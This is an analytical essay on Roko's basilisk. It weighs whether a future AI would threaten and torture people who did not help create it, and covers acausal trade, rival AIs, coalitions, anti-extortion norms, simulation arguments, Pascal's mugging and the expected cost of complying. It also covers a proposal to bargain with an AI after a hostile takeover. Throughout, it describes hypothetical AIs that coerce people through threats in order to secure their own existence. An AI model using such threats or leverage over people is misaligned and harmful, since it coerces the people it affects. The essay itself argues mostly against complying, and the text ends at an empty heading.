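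The AI wants to exist and gets help if people expect punishment, whether or not it actually punishes anyone. These facts therefore don't show whether it will punish. That depends on whether people can tell an AI that will punish from one that won't, and someone who takes this into account will probably conclude that the AI won't punish. That person won't help out of fear, so the AI has no reason to punish them.

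The asker also recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that it would be rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe whose only goal is paperclips. The asker argued that if two such different minds can cooperate without ever meeting, imprecise knowledge alone can't prevent acausal trade, so it may not prevent acausal blackmail either.

I don't think this works. By Yudkowsky's own account, cooperation also needs strong knowledge of the other player, so the example doesn't show that a rough model is enough. With the points that Kimi's copies played for, two players who think alike should cooperate only if there is more than a 75% chance that their choices will match. Both players also want to cooperate, so each has a reason to make itself easy to understand. The target of a threat, however, has a reason to avoid understanding the AI well enough to tell whether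 it would punish, because that understanding makes punishment worthwhile.

A better argument for the asker comes from work on how agents could reason about each other without simulation. Raemon argues that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would take a detailed simulation and probably a planet-sized brain, so vaguely imagining an AI doesn't count. But Raemon also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks short proofs would be much more efficient than simulation.

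Critch's example is a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". The lemma states that if you can prove

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

then you can prove *x* itself, and the argument takes only six lines. Let *x* be "both of us cooperate". Suppose each agent's rule is to cooperate if it can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. The lemma then shows that both cooperate, and neither has had to simulate the other simulating it, and so on for ever.

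So a small brain doesn't necessarily prevent the proof. But the proof needs a premise about how the other agent decides. One might get that premise by reading the agent's code, but an AI that nobody has written has no code to read. A person can assume that the AI follows a rule of the right kind, but they could assume this just as easily if it followed some other rule.

This makes the objection strong, but not quite a proof. As with the fixed mathematical structures discussed earlier, there is no settled theory of how a person would have reasoned if the AI's decision procedure had produced a different output. Someone might therefore argue that a tiny dependence remains, and with the figures above, a dependence of one part in a million is enough.

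A superintelligence could probably check this person by person. According to one commenter, someone once asked Soares whether it could really push the relevant probability below something like one in 10^24, and he answered "Flatly: yes." His confidence is hard to verify, but the commenter reasonably explains that the AI would know the person had no way of knowing. Anyone whose forecast did depend on the AI's policy would presumably have reached it through something like mathematics or a study of the AI's design, not by finding the story frightening.

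### What the AI could know about the person

Even if the AI does punish people, it has to find those who refused. Another participant in the thread thought this was impossible by definition, because "acausal" means that no information passes in either direction. The AI would have only its prior beliefs about every possible being that might think about acausal trade. The participant suggested, as a modest figure, that each side has 10^100 possibilities to consider. If all are equally likely, the chance that the two sides pick each other is one in 10^200, which is too small to matter.

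The asker replied that people on LessWrong don't use the word "acausal" this way. They apply it to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied the player by ordinary means. The participant answered that Newcomb's problem isn't acausal for that reason, and that a threat from a future AI in our universe isn't acausal either.

In the sense used here, an acausal threat involves no message to the target, but the threatener can still learn about the target. A future AI on Earth could read old forum posts, donation records and employment histories, so the figure of one in 10^200 doesn't apply to it. But the person can't receive information from the future AI, so these records don't help them tell whether it is bluffing.

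The asker's later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (April 2026), describes three ways the AI could look for targets. It could examine the planet where it emerged, for example by searching the internet for people who thought about it and defied it. It could simulate roughly average human minds, using data about people to make them realistic. Or it could simulate whole classes of people, or even aliens, who might have been in a similar position.

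Searching the records gives the closest connection to a person's choice, but the records would leave a lot out. Someone who considers the threat on a walk and decides to ignore it leaves no trace, and someone who joins an AI company may have done so for the salary. If the person has died by the time the AI exists, the AI would also need enough information about their brain to recreate them. That was the first item on the list of unlikely events behind the commenter's estimate of one in ten billion. The AI could skip this step for people who are still alive.

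An AI that simulates average minds needs less information, but its simulations are less connected to any particular person. Suppose the AI simulates a typical reader of the argument, finds that this reader refuses, and punishes a thousand copies. A real reader who helped would not have prevented this. A proponent of FDT might say that the real reader's choice also settles the simulated reader's, if both run the same procedure. But people who read the same argument reach different conclusions, so they can't all be running the same procedure in the relevant sense. As the AI leaves out more detail, its copies' choices depend more on its own picture of humanity and less on what any particular person decided.

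### A person who may already be in a simulation

If the AI is already simulating the person, it can easily find out what they choose by watching. Then *t* is close to 1 and *u* is close to 0, and the person's choice causes the punishment in the ordinary way.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another forum post, argues that thinking about the threat is evidence of being in such a simulation. It compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, with about seven billion people, of whom perhaps one in 10,000 ever thinks about the threat. On the second, people who gave in to the argument have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all thinking about it. The post uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all observers. Your probability of thinking about the threat is then 0.0001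 on the first hypothesis and nearly 1 on the second, so thinking about it multiplies the odds of the second by about 10,000.

How much this matters depends on the odds beforehand. Someone who started at one in a billion would end up at about one in 100,000. The post's author also concedes that the same reasoning would favour any hypothesis on which most observers have your exact thoughts. For example, wondering whether to descale the kettle would be equally good evidence that the universe is full of simulated people wondering the same thing. In the comments, the author considered another way of reasoning, in which exactly one observer has the author's experiences on either hypothesis. Considering the question would then be no evidence for either. The author didn't know which way of reasoning was right.

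It is also unclear why anyone would run these simulations. The author suggested that the simulators might fear that they are simulated themselves, and that somebody will punish them if they don't punish others. A commenter replied that such agents would spend their time placating their own simulator, who probably wouldn't care about people who died long ago. The argument could still work if each simulator demanded that the next one punish people, in a chain that might go on until the end of the universe, but there is no particular reason to expect such a chain.

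The asker suggested a different motive. The AI might simulate a vast number of minds that could have created it, just accurately enough that they couldn't tell they were simulated. Helping inside a simulation doesn't create the AI, so the purpose must be to influence real people, who can't tell whether they are simulated. If the AI ran 999 simulations for every real person, a real person who knew this would put their chance of being real at one in a thousand.

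But a real person has to guess how many simulations a future AI will run, and they would make the same guess if the AI ran none. The AI can therefore skip the simulations for the same reason that it can skip the punishment.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi reverses the roles, with humans using simulations to influence an AI by offering it a reward. He proposes that if humanity ever builds a superintelligence that shares its values, people should use it to simulate worlds where a hostile AI has just taken over, and give ten planets in the real universe to any simulated AI that leaves Earth's population alone. An AI that can't tell whether it is simulated loses one planet by sparing humanity if it is real, and gains ten if it is simulated. If it simply wants as many planets as possible, it should spare humanity whenever it thinks its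 chance of being simulated is above one in eleven.

Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses. Such an AI would consider the total the simulators are offering, so it would see no advantage in a million simulations worth ten planets each over one worth ten million planets. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises expected utility, but thought the first AI to take over might not be one. Soares's objection offers little reassurance to someone afraid of torture. They care a great deal about what they themselves will experience, so the proportion of people like them who are simulated matters to them.

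Soares also doubted that simulators could pick out the AIs that really exist from the huge number that might exist. He withdrew this point after a private discussion with Matolcsi. The simulators could wait until an evolved species near them was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that AI as their sample. More generally, AIs should accept the offer if they can't tell whether they are real or simulated and the simulated ones have the same range of values as the real ones. This supports the asker's view that a simulator doesn't need an exact copy of anybody.

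An AI offered Matolcsi's deal would have some evidence of humans' intentions, whereas a person wondering whether a future AI will simulate and punish them has no statement of its intentions to read. Commenters under Matolcsi's post pointed out that nobody today can bind future humans to keep the deal, and one replied that an AI would still find it worthwhile if it thought there was a 50% chance that they would. The AI would have some basis for such an estimate, because it could read the post and see that some humans want to keep the deal and why.

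### An alien who is easier to predict

One forum poster accepted that people can't predict a superintelligence well enough for it to threaten them, and instead imagined an alien of roughly human intelligence that controls a superintelligent AI somewhere in the quantum multiverse. The alien has the AI simulate other branches, finds a person who has thought of this possibility, and resolves to torture copies of that person unless they do what it wants. The poster thought a person might be able to model the alien accurately enough for the threat to work, because the alien isn't superintelligent.

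A commenter doubted even this, because people are hard to predict and we know nothing about aliens. A more basic problem is that the alien can ask a superintelligence, before torturing anyone, whether the person would have acted differently if the alien had been bluffing. The alien's decision then depends on the answer, which the person can predict no better than before.

The alien would also find it harder than an AI on Earth to learn what the person chose, because it has no records from our branch and can't receive any. Its AI would have to calculate our world's history accurately enough to get one person's decision right, and another commenter argued that this is far beyond the physical limits of computation.

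The poster replied to worries about improbability that, if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every possible alien exists in some branch. But that branch can have almost no weight. The poster thought the alien could make up for this by running an enormous number of copies. If its branch had 10^−30 of the weight of ours, it would need to run about 10^30 copies of a person before that person was as likely to be a copy as the original, even assuming that each copy counts as much as a flesh-and-blood person in the same branch. The person on Earth can't see into that branch, so they would be just as worried if the alien had run no copies.

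## Weighing rival AIs with opposite demands

Almost any AI with goals would achieve more of them by existing, so it has an incentive to secure its own creation. But if one AI takes control of a world, the others generally don't, so raising the measure of one tends to lower the measure of some others. A person who helps one AI is therefore working against its competitors, which have the same motive for making threats.

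### The AI that punishes another AI's helpers

Interstice, a LessWrong user named in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, turned this into an objection. Suppose AI A will punish people who don't help to create it. Another possible AI, B, may want to exist, hate A, and punish people who *did* help A. Anyone who gives in to A would then risk being punished by B.

The asker answered that few AIs have an opposite. If one AI wants to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, there is unlikely to be another that wants exactly the reverse. That is probably true, but B only has to want the same world to be A's rival, just as a bakery and a bookshop are rivals when they bid for the same premises, even though neither objects to what the other sells.

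Another commenter added two more AIs: C, which punishes people for wasting their time on this sort of question, and D, which rewards them for it with coupons for unlimited ice cream. C and D are easy to dismiss because neither gains anything from doing this. B is harder to dismiss because everything the asker says about A's motive is equally true of B's.

The asker mainly replied that A's threat is the more obvious one, because far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who didn't help it than of an AI that punishes those who did. The asker called the familiar version a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Interstice, the commenter mentioned earlier, thought that an AI's prominence has very little effect on whether anyone builds it. The asker conceded this, but thought that prominence could still affect what an AI chooses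 to do.

This point has some merit, because *f* in the earlier formula depends on how many people respond to the threat, and nobody responds to a threat they have never thought of. A famous threat might therefore be worth making when an obscure one isn't.

However, the famous threat is that "an AI" will punish people who didn't help create it, without specifying which AI, so B can use it just as well as A can. Somebody who spent ten years helping A did not spend them helping B, so B can punish that person by following the same simple rule. The asker held that a simple threatener is likelier than one that punishes people for obeying the simple threatener. This would favour A if B's threat were a complicated reaction to A's, but B's threat doesn't need to refer to A.

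The asker also distinguished a future controlled by a single AI from one in which many AIs keep to shared norms, and considered only the first dangerous. Interstice pointed out that rivals matter in the first as well, if more than one AI could have taken control. The asker's argument is about the proportion of worlds in which A exists, so it has to include the worlds in which B won.

### Which way the balance tips

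Suppose that refusing to help A carries a 0.003 chance of punishment by A, and that helping A carries a 0.002 chance of punishment by B. Suppose also that the two punishments are equally bad, that A punishes only people who refuse to help it, and that B punishes only people who help A. Helping A then lowers the chance of punishment from 0.003 to 0.002. If the chance of punishment by B were 0.004 instead, helping A would raise the chance of punishment to 0.004.

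| | Risk if you refuse A | Risk if you help A | Effect of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's figure is 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| B's figure is 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | +0.001 |

The numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise with real ones. What a person should do depends on the difference between two small quantities, and nobody can estimate either closely enough to tell which is larger. If each figure in the first pair could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the effect of helping could be anything from a fall of 0.0298 to a rise of 0.0197.

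The answer also depends on details of the AIs' policies that no one can know. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally likely AIs each have a baseline measure of 0.0008. Suppose the AI that arrives has a 1% chance of following through on its threat. If each AI punishes everyone who didn't help that particular AI, a person who helps nobody runs a risk of 0.008, and helping one AI reduces it to 0.007992. But if each AI punishes only people who helped a competitor, a person who helps nobody runs no risk, and a person who helps one AI runs a risk of 0.007992 from the other 999. Helping one AI is safer only if the person is more than 99.9% sure that the AIs punish people for failing to help and not for helping a competitor.

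One commenter made a similar point more generally. Two nearly identical stories about a vengeful AI can call for opposite actions, so a person can't work out what to do by averaging over the stories. The asker objected that this argument would also rule out calculating in most ordinary decisions, where precision is impossible too, and that physicists often get good approximations to sums over infinitely many paths. That is a fair answer to the claim that calculation is hopeless in principle. But an approximation helps only when its errors are smaller than the result, and here changing one clause of an AI's policy reverses the result.

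The asker was right, though, that not knowing the two figures doesn't make them equal. If a friend hands you two sealed envelopes of cash, your ignorance is no reason to think they contain the same amount, but it is a reason not to pay much to choose between them. The asker allowed that the probabilities might be below 1% or even 0.1%, and claimed only that on balance they favour obeying. Supporting that claim requires evidence that bears differently on A and B, and A's wish to exist isn't such evidence.

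### Helping all of them at once

*Many gods refutation and instrumental goals*, a short LessWrong thread, discusses whether a person could satisfy rival AIs by donating to AI research. There are too many possible AIs for a person to obey any one of them, but nearly all of them want to exist, so the donation would seem to benefit them all. The poster still thought the number of possible AIs mattered more, because an AI could punish people for not having helped it in particular, and because a small change today could lead to a very different AI later.

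The second reason is better. As we saw, a project that finishes early may produce a different AI rather than the same one sooner. The AI that would have arrived on the original date then never exists in that world. That AI has the same incentive to secure its own creation as the others, so it would want people today to go more slowly.

In the earlier example, general help for AI research added 2 × 10^−6 to the measure of worlds with some AI. If the same help changes which AI arrives in 0.1% of the worlds where an AI would have existed anyway, it moves 8 × 10^−4 of measure from some AIs to others, 400 times as much as it adds. General help might therefore mostly favour some AIs at the expense of others, without the helper knowing which.

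A few AIs might also prefer not to exist. One commenter gave the example of AM, the tormented and sadistic computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", and suggested that such minds might be rare but feel very strongly about it. Such an AI would have reason to punish people for giving AI research any help at all. The asker seems correct that an AI is much more likely to want to exist than not, since most goals are easier for an AI to achieve if it exists. But the few exceptions would still count on B's side of the calculation, along with all the AIs that faster research displaces.

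### Whether AIs indifferent to humans would act as a bloc

The asker's most ambitious reply is that the rival AIs might cooperate. On this view, most possible AIs are indifferent to humans. Despite their other differences, they would all be willing to cause human pain in exchange for existing in more worlds, so they could agree to make a common threat. B would then stop punishing A's helpers, and people would face a single demand.

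*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* supports this by pointing out that timeless decision theory was developed largely to solve coordination problems. It argues that if AIs can compete through acausal reasoning, they should also be able to cooperate through it, and would gain more by doing so.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* develops a theory of this kind of cooperation, starting from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each get a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D" without consulting one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off replying D. But each player gets $38 if all 20 reply C, and only $5 if all 20 reply D. If the players know that they think alike, each can expect the others to make the same choice,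 and C looks like the better reply. Oesterheld argues that the same holds for agents in distant parts of a multiverse, even if they have different goals, as long as they reason about such cases in similar ways.

The 1,000 AIs could be in this position. Suppose that if they all threaten people, the resulting help adds 2 × 10^−6 to the measure of worlds with some AI, so that each AI gains 2 × 10^−9. If carrying out the punishment loses an AI a millionth of what a world is worth to it, each AI loses 8 × 10^−10 on average, because it pays only in the 0.0008 of worlds where it exists. Each is better off if they all make the threat. An AI that decided alone would add only a thousandth of the help and receive only a thousandth of what it added, or 2 × 10^−12, which is far less than it would lose. So a bloc could make threats worthwhile that no member would make by itself. (If punishment loses an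 AI only a trillionth of a world, each would gain by threatening even without the others.)

Interstice doubted that AIs are natural allies just because they all lack human values. They are likely to differ from one another as much as they differ from human-friendly AIs, and they look alike only because we know so little about any of them.

A single shared interest can be enough to unite a coalition. The asker could point out that people who don't own cars have little else in common and might still all vote for cheaper buses. But the AIs' shared interest is narrow, because they gain together only in worlds that would otherwise have had no AI, and everywhere else one member's gain is another's loss. They would also have to agree on what people should do. In a later comment, the asker, who posts on the forum as Horosphere, considered a coalition that would reward people, or at least not punish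 them, for building a less "parochial" AI, one that represents the AIs of all evolved species and not just Earth's. Horosphere acknowledged that building it might take valuable time. Such a coalition's demand would conflict with that of an AI that wanted to be built as soon as possible, so even within the bloc a person might not be able to satisfy everyone.

The bloc also has no obvious reason to leave out AIs that care about humans. Oesterheld concludes that everyone who reasons this way should promote a weighted sum of all the collaborators' goals. A human-friendly AI that used the same decision theory would be one of the collaborators, and it would object strongly to torture. The threat is worth only about a billionth of a world to each of the others, so the friendly AI wouldn't have to offer them much to drop the threat. The asker expected the indifferent AIs to outbid the few friendly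 ones, but that depends on how many friendly ones there are and how much they would give up, and nobody knows either.

Interstice thought that human-friendly values might be the largest single group. Developers will either partly succeed in giving an AI the values they intended or fail. If they fail, the AI could have almost any values, so each particular set is very unlikely. For example, if partial success has a 20% chance and failure is equally likely to produce any of 100 unrelated goals, the friendly group has a 20% share and each of the others has 0.8%. The friendly group is then 25 times as large as any other, though still far from a majority.

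This helps only if the other 100 don't combine, because together they would outnumber the friendly group by four to one. It also assumes that developers who fail produce an AI with a nearly random goal. That is doubtful, because AIs are trained on human writing and for human purposes. A near miss might produce an AI with some human values, such as a taste for revenge, but not others. A friendly AI could also make threats. Roko's original AI was benevolent, and was supposed to threaten people for that reason.

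### Shared norms against extortion

Critch thinks that people who worry about bargains with one particular AI are focusing on the wrong question. If agents can reason about one another without contact, negotiating separately with every other agent is inefficient. They would do better to work out general rules that nearly all of them could accept, and follow those. Critch calls the result acausal normalcy because he expects the rules to resemble ordinary human decency.

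Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch expects a rule of this kind, such as "get my consent before you enter my home", to have much wider appeal across the universe than one like "copy this season's fashions". A threat to torture people unless they build you would plainly violate a rule about respecting boundaries.

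Interstice added the economic argument that extortion tends to produce an outcome that both parties could improve on. If A wants B's help and would use resources to punish B for refusing, there is usually some arrangement in which A trades those resources for B's help instead. Agents choosing rules for everybody would therefore prefer to rule out threats.

Someone has to enforce such a rule, and another commenter claimed to be already committed to opposing any agent that sets out to make things worse for others, and anyone who assists one. The asker wondered what would happen in an endless hierarchy of enforcers, each punishing the level below, with the threatening AI on every even-numbered level. The commenter expected the cooperative side to be stronger, because "prevent this kind of harm in general" is a simpler policy to agree on than the many peculiar reasons individual agents might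 have for causing it. The asker agreed that it is simpler, but replied that humanity may be about to create the only superintelligence in this universe, in which case there might be nobody nearby to prevent the harm.

The asker's more serious objection is that the rules might protect AIs but not humans. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* defines an acausal norm as a rule that benefits every mind in some group if most of them follow it, and that many of them can recognize as beneficial. Humans may not belong to that group. They can't reason fluently about acausal agreements, and superintelligences might exclude them as people exclude the microbes they kill with soap. A reader of Critch's argument had a related worry that the more powerful an agent is, the less it gains from cooperating, and that an agent that knew it was the most powerful of all would gain nothing.

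One answer is that no AI can be sure it is at the top. There may be minds as far above A as A is above us, so A would be safer under a rule that protects the weaker party. The asker considered this but pointed out that an AI might have good reason to believe it was above every boundary that mattered.

The objection is also in some tension with the rest of the asker's case. If humans reason too poorly about superintelligences to take part in their agreements, perhaps they also reason too poorly for their forecasts to depend on what an AI would really do, and then the AI has no reason to carry out its threats. This isn't decisive, because being able to take part in an agreement is different from being able to respond to a threat. A dog can't keep a contract, but its owner can frighten it. Still, the asker needs humans to understand AIs well enough for the threats to work but too poorly for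 the norms to cover humans, and there is no independent reason to think that human understanding falls within that range.

Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey the norms automatically, and humans often break the human versions. So the norms are best treated as making threats less likely by an unknown amount. If they made both threats in the earlier example 100 times less likely, the figures 0.003 and 0.002 would become 0.00003 and 0.00002, and helping A would lower the risk by only 0.00001. A norm that restrains A and B equally makes both threats much smaller but doesn't help a person judge which is greater.

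### Arguments from counting

Several people in the question thread argued that the danger is negligible because there are so many possibilities. They did not compare any particular AIs.

One of them, a participant who gave each side 10^100 possibilities to consider, concluded that the expected gain from acausal trade was too close to zero to be worth any thought. (The same participant thought the true number was more like 10 to the power of 10^20.) The asker rightly questioned why all the possibilities should be equally likely. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, but someone guessing a ten-letter word in a novel would think "everything" more likely than "xqjzvkwpbf". Suppose that on each side, 1,000 fairly natural possibilities equally share half of the total probability, and the other half is spread over the 10^100. Each of the 1,000 then has a probability of 0.0005, and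 the chance that a given pair of them pick each other is about one in four million, compared with one in 10^200 under equal probabilities. Adding more possibilities to the long list doesn't change this, as long as they all share that other half.

The warning holds only for distant beings. It is hard to say which possibilities are natural for an alien in another branch that shares no history with us and has no records of us, and the weights may well be spread extremely thinly across them. The list of possibilities is much shorter for an AI built on Earth.

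A second argument is that most possible worlds contain no such AI. The commenter who made it compared possible worlds to possible children. For every child a couple has, there are vastly many others they could have had, and in general far more things could exist than do. The asker accepted this but still expected a threatening AI in a substantial share of the futures that could follow from the present.

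The comparison shows why counting possibilities isn't enough to estimate a probability. Any particular child's exact genes were extremely unlikely beforehand, but the couple may have been quite likely to have a child. An AI specified down to its last line of code is similarly improbable, but "an AI that punishes people who refused to help it" is a large category, and the number of AIs in it doesn't determine their total probability. The argument is right that each added condition lowers the probability of such an AI. It has to exist, use the right decision theory, care about other worlds, follow through and find the right people. If we judged each of these five conditions to have a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the category would have a probability of one in 100,000, however many possible worlds there were.

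The third argument, that a finite harm divided by practically infinite possibilities is zero, wrongly assumes that the harm must be divided equally. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on continue for ever and add up to 1. If the first possibility involves 100 units of harm, it contributes 50 to the expected total, however many others follow it. No one can give equal weights to an infinite list, because they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were anything more. Simplicity weights avoid this by shrinking as descriptions get longer. The argument is still partly right, since all but a few of the possibilities must have very small weights. These can matter only if the harms grow as fast as the weights shrink, which raises the separate question of how to treat tiny chances of enormous harms.

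### Whether the wish to exist breaks the symmetry in Pascal's wager

The asker insisted that the threat differs from Pascal's wager because a future AI would want to exist. Whether this matters depends on where the symmetry in the wager comes from. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) traces the objection to Diderot and Voltaire, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that there is more than one religion to bet on. Later philosophers invented gods of their own, such as one who rewards only people who prefer Chardonnay to every other wine. Pasternack's own example is a god who requires us to wear purple slippers indoors.

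The slipper god is a problem for Pascal because the rewards are infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected reward, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the god of a major religion to the slipper god. With finite stakes, the tie disappears. If two gods would each impose 1,000 units of harm, and one has a probability of 0.01 and the other 10^−12, their expected harms are 10 units and a billionth of a unit. The objection therefore doesn't automatically apply to an AI whose punishments are finite, and invented AIs such as C and D don't cancel out A merely by being possible.

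Defenders of Pascal have sought principled ways to exclude invented gods. The philosopher Jeff Jordan proposed ignoring any god without a living tradition behind it, since generations of believers have examined the traditional ones. Pasternack replies that those generations also believed that demons spread disease, so their approval is weak evidence. The asker's appeal to the fame of Roko's idea has the same weakness if fame is supposed to show that the idea is true. In the AI's case, unlike the religious one, fame also matters because a threat can influence more people when more have heard of it. But as we saw, this helps every AI that makes the same threat.

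Pasternack's own approach excludes gods using conditions already built into the wager. One is that everyone who makes the same choice must get the same result if the hypothesis is true. Trickster gods such as Loki fail this condition because they might reward one worshipper and punish another on a whim, so there is no value to enter in the table. An AI that hurts people unpredictably also fails, but B passes because it treats everyone who helped A alike.

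*Many gods refutation and instrumental goals* gives a more useful reply, which is that developers build systems that do something people will pay for, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. Most possible minds couldn't do anything people would pay for, so nearly all of the probability belongs to a tiny fraction of them. Arguments that treat all possible AIs alike are therefore unreliable, although, as the paper also says, their conclusion might be right for some other reason.

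*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* similarly argues for taking the threat more seriously than Pascal's wager, because the AI belongs to a small part of the space of possible worlds. It would originate on the same planet as the people it threatens, perhaps within a few decades of their thinking about it, and would have an ordinary causal connection to them.

All of this breaks the symmetry between A and the invented AIs. An AI is more likely to threaten people if it has a reason to, such as wanting to exist. But A's real competitors want to exist just as much. Companies on this planet would also build them in the next few decades, for the same commercial reasons. Considering only realistic AIs therefore rules out the invented ones but not B.

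## Deciding whether to comply or refuse

People often guard against dangers they think unlikely, so a person could have a reason to comply with the AI's threat without believing that it will ever punish anyone. Let *d* be the amount by which complying lowers the probability of punishment, and *H* the harm the punishment would do. The target should comply only if

*d* × *H* > the cost of complying

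*d* is the product of the chance that somebody builds the AI, the chance that it threatens people, the chance that it follows through, and *t* − *u*, which is how much more likely the AI is to pick out a person who refused than one who helped. If the AI's chance of existing is 0.9 and the other three figures are each 0.1, *d* is 0.0009.

### Two estimates of what complying changes

In the question thread, the asker estimated *d* at more than 1/1,000, or even 1/100, while a commenter estimated it at about 1 in 10 billion, give or take two orders of magnitude.

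Suppose the punishment would be a million times as bad as complying. Complying is then worthwhile if *d* is above one in a million.

| Estimate | *d* | *d* × *H*, if complying costs 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker, higher figure | 1/100 | 10,000 | comply |
| Asker, lower figure | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | comply |
| Commenter, top of the range | 10^−8 | 0.01 | refuse |
| Commenter, best guess | 10^−10 | 0.0001 | refuse |
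| Commenter, bottom of the range | 10^−12 | 0.000001 | refuse |

The commenter listed five conditions that would all have to hold: (1) enough information about the person's brain survives to recreate them; (2) the AI thinks it worthwhile to simulate them; (3) it objects to what they did strongly enough to torture them instead of using the simulation for something else; (4) it has some motive, such as anger, for hurting people who can no longer affect anything; and (5) no other powerful AI stops it. The commenter gave no separate probabilities, but if each condition had a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 1 in 10 billion. If each had a 1 in 4 chance, it would be about 1 in 1,000. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each condition can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about the total.

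The asker replied that the AI would not have to be angry, because punishing people would be a means to existing in more worlds, and that there might be no other AI to interfere. The asker is right about anger, but an AI that people help because of what they expect it to do can skip the punishment itself. A one in four chance that it punishes people anyway therefore seems far too high. A rival AI with the opposite demand could even make *d* negative. Nobody can defend 1 in 10 billion as a measurement, but both considerations count against the asker's much higher figure.

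By comparison, the chance that somebody builds the AI makes little difference. In the example above, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises *d* ninefold, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, whereas the thread's two estimates differ by a factor of between ten million and a hundred million. A ninefold increase could change the decision only for someone who was already close to the borderline. With the higher chance, the AI also gains only a ninth as much by adding worlds, which makes threats less attractive to it. Becoming convinced that a powerful AI is coming therefore gives someone hardly any new reason to comply with a threat.

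### What complying costs other people

The harm done by complying may be much more than a millionth of the harm of the punishment. Complying means helping to build a machine that tortures people, and most of that harm falls on others.

In the earlier example, one person's help raised the AI's measure by 10^−10. If that AI would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, who would otherwise have survived, helping it causes 0.8 deaths on average. On the asker's lower estimate, the same help reduces the helper's own chance of torture by 0.001. Someone who cared about everybody equally would comply only if the torture were more than 800 times as bad as a death. On the commenter's best guess, the torture would have to be more than eight billion times as bad.

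The asker might accept the figure of 800, since a superintelligence could make torture far worse than any ordinary death. In a later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the asker acknowledges that complying is bad and could lead to terrible things being done to others. The asker also grants that refusing may be the morally right choice, but doubts that anyone has the courage to refuse.

The post also asks readers to imagine that they gave the AI a probability of 0.1%, ignored it, and were then tortured. They would probably think they hadn't fully understood the risk, and avoiding such pain would matter to them more than anything else. The post takes this as a reason not to accept even a 0.1% chance. A commenter replied that this focuses too much on how bad the outcome is and too little on how likely it is. Suffering has to be likely enough, as well as extreme enough, to outweigh everything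 else.

The commenter's reply seems right. Someone injured by a meteorite at home will wish they had gone out, but that is no reason for the rest of us to leave our houses. Imagining the worst outcome gives us an idea of *H* but no information about *d*.

In this argument, the AI and the target are also supposed to reason in opposite ways. The AI follows the policy that looked best beforehand, while the target judges the choice as they would after learning that they had lost. If the target also judged it beforehand, a 0.1% chance of torture would count for only 0.1% as much as certain torture. That might still justify complying, but only if 0.1% is a reasonable estimate.

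### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem of Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon stops Pascal and asks for his wallet, promising to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that even with a one in 1,000 chance that he is honest, Pascal should accept an offer of 2,000 times the money. Pascal answers that so large a payment is even less likely. The mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal has agreed to multiply probabilities by values, so he hands over the wallet.

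Pascal's mugging works because the mugger can name a larger reward more easily than Pascal can justify a smaller probability. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger instead demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers to simulate and kill more people than anyone could count. A person who pays can expect him to come back and make the threat again.

Whether the AI's threat resembles this depends on *d*. If *d* is 1/1,000, it does not, since people sensibly buy insurance against risks of that size. The asker rejected the comparison for this reason, and pointed out that we expect somebody to build a superintelligence. But that expectation supports only one of the four figures that make up *d*, and the other three could still be tiny.

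If *d* is 1 in 10 billion, complying is worthwhile only if the punishment is more than ten billion times as bad as complying. The asker could reply that a superintelligence might make the torture last as long as it liked, and one of the asker's comments mentions a number of years too large to write out. But if *H* can grow without limit, the AI is in the same position as the mugger, because complying is worthwhile for any *d* above zero, however strong the evidence that the AI is unlikely to follow through.

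One remedy is a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can count as. Suppose the worst possible outcome counts as a billion times as bad as complying. If the probability of torture is 1 in 10 billion, the risk is at most a tenth as bad as complying, however long the torture would last. At the asker's estimate of 1 in 1,000, the risk could still be a million times as bad as complying, so a limit this high doesn't help someone who accepts that estimate. A limit also implies that beyond some point a much longer torture is hardly any worse, which is difficult to believe about one's own suffering.

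Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If the threshold is one in ten million, the commenter's whole range falls below it and the asker's figures stay above it, so the two would still disagree. A threshold can also lead people to ignore small risks that add up. A seat belt might have, say, a one in 50 million chance of saving your life on one short drive. Someone who ignored that risk on each of 50,000 drives would run a total risk of one in a thousand. The threshold therefore has to apply to a whole habit or policy, and it isn't always clear which acts belong together.

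Both remedies have drawbacks, but rejecting them still doesn't justify complying. If harms have no limit, complying also carries tiny chances of immense disasters, such as punishment by a rival AI. The sums for complying and refusing may then have no definite total, in which case the test gives no answer.

The AI also differs from the mugger in a way that favours refusing. The mugger can add another million victims just by mentioning them, whereas the AI must use resources to carry out its threat. More elaborate punishments use more resources, which makes the AI less likely to carry them out. So *d* should shrink as *H* grows, though it may not shrink fast enough.

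### Refusing as a policy

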